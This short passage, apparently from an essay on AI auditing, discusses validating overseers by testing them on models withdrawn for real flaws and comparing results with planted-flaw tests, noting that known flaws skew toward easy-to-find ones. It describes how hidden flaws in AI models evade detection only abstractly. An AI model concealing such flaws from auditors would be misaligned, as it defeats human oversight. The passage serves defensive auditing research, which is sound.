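Organisations could also test overseers on models that they withdrew after discovering a real flaw, although the models assumed to be sound and used for comparison might have hidden flaws too. If overseers do well with planted flaws and badly with real ones, the planted flaws were probably too easy. Withdrawn models overrepresent flaws that somebody was able to find, so this test may still be easier than an audit of a new model.
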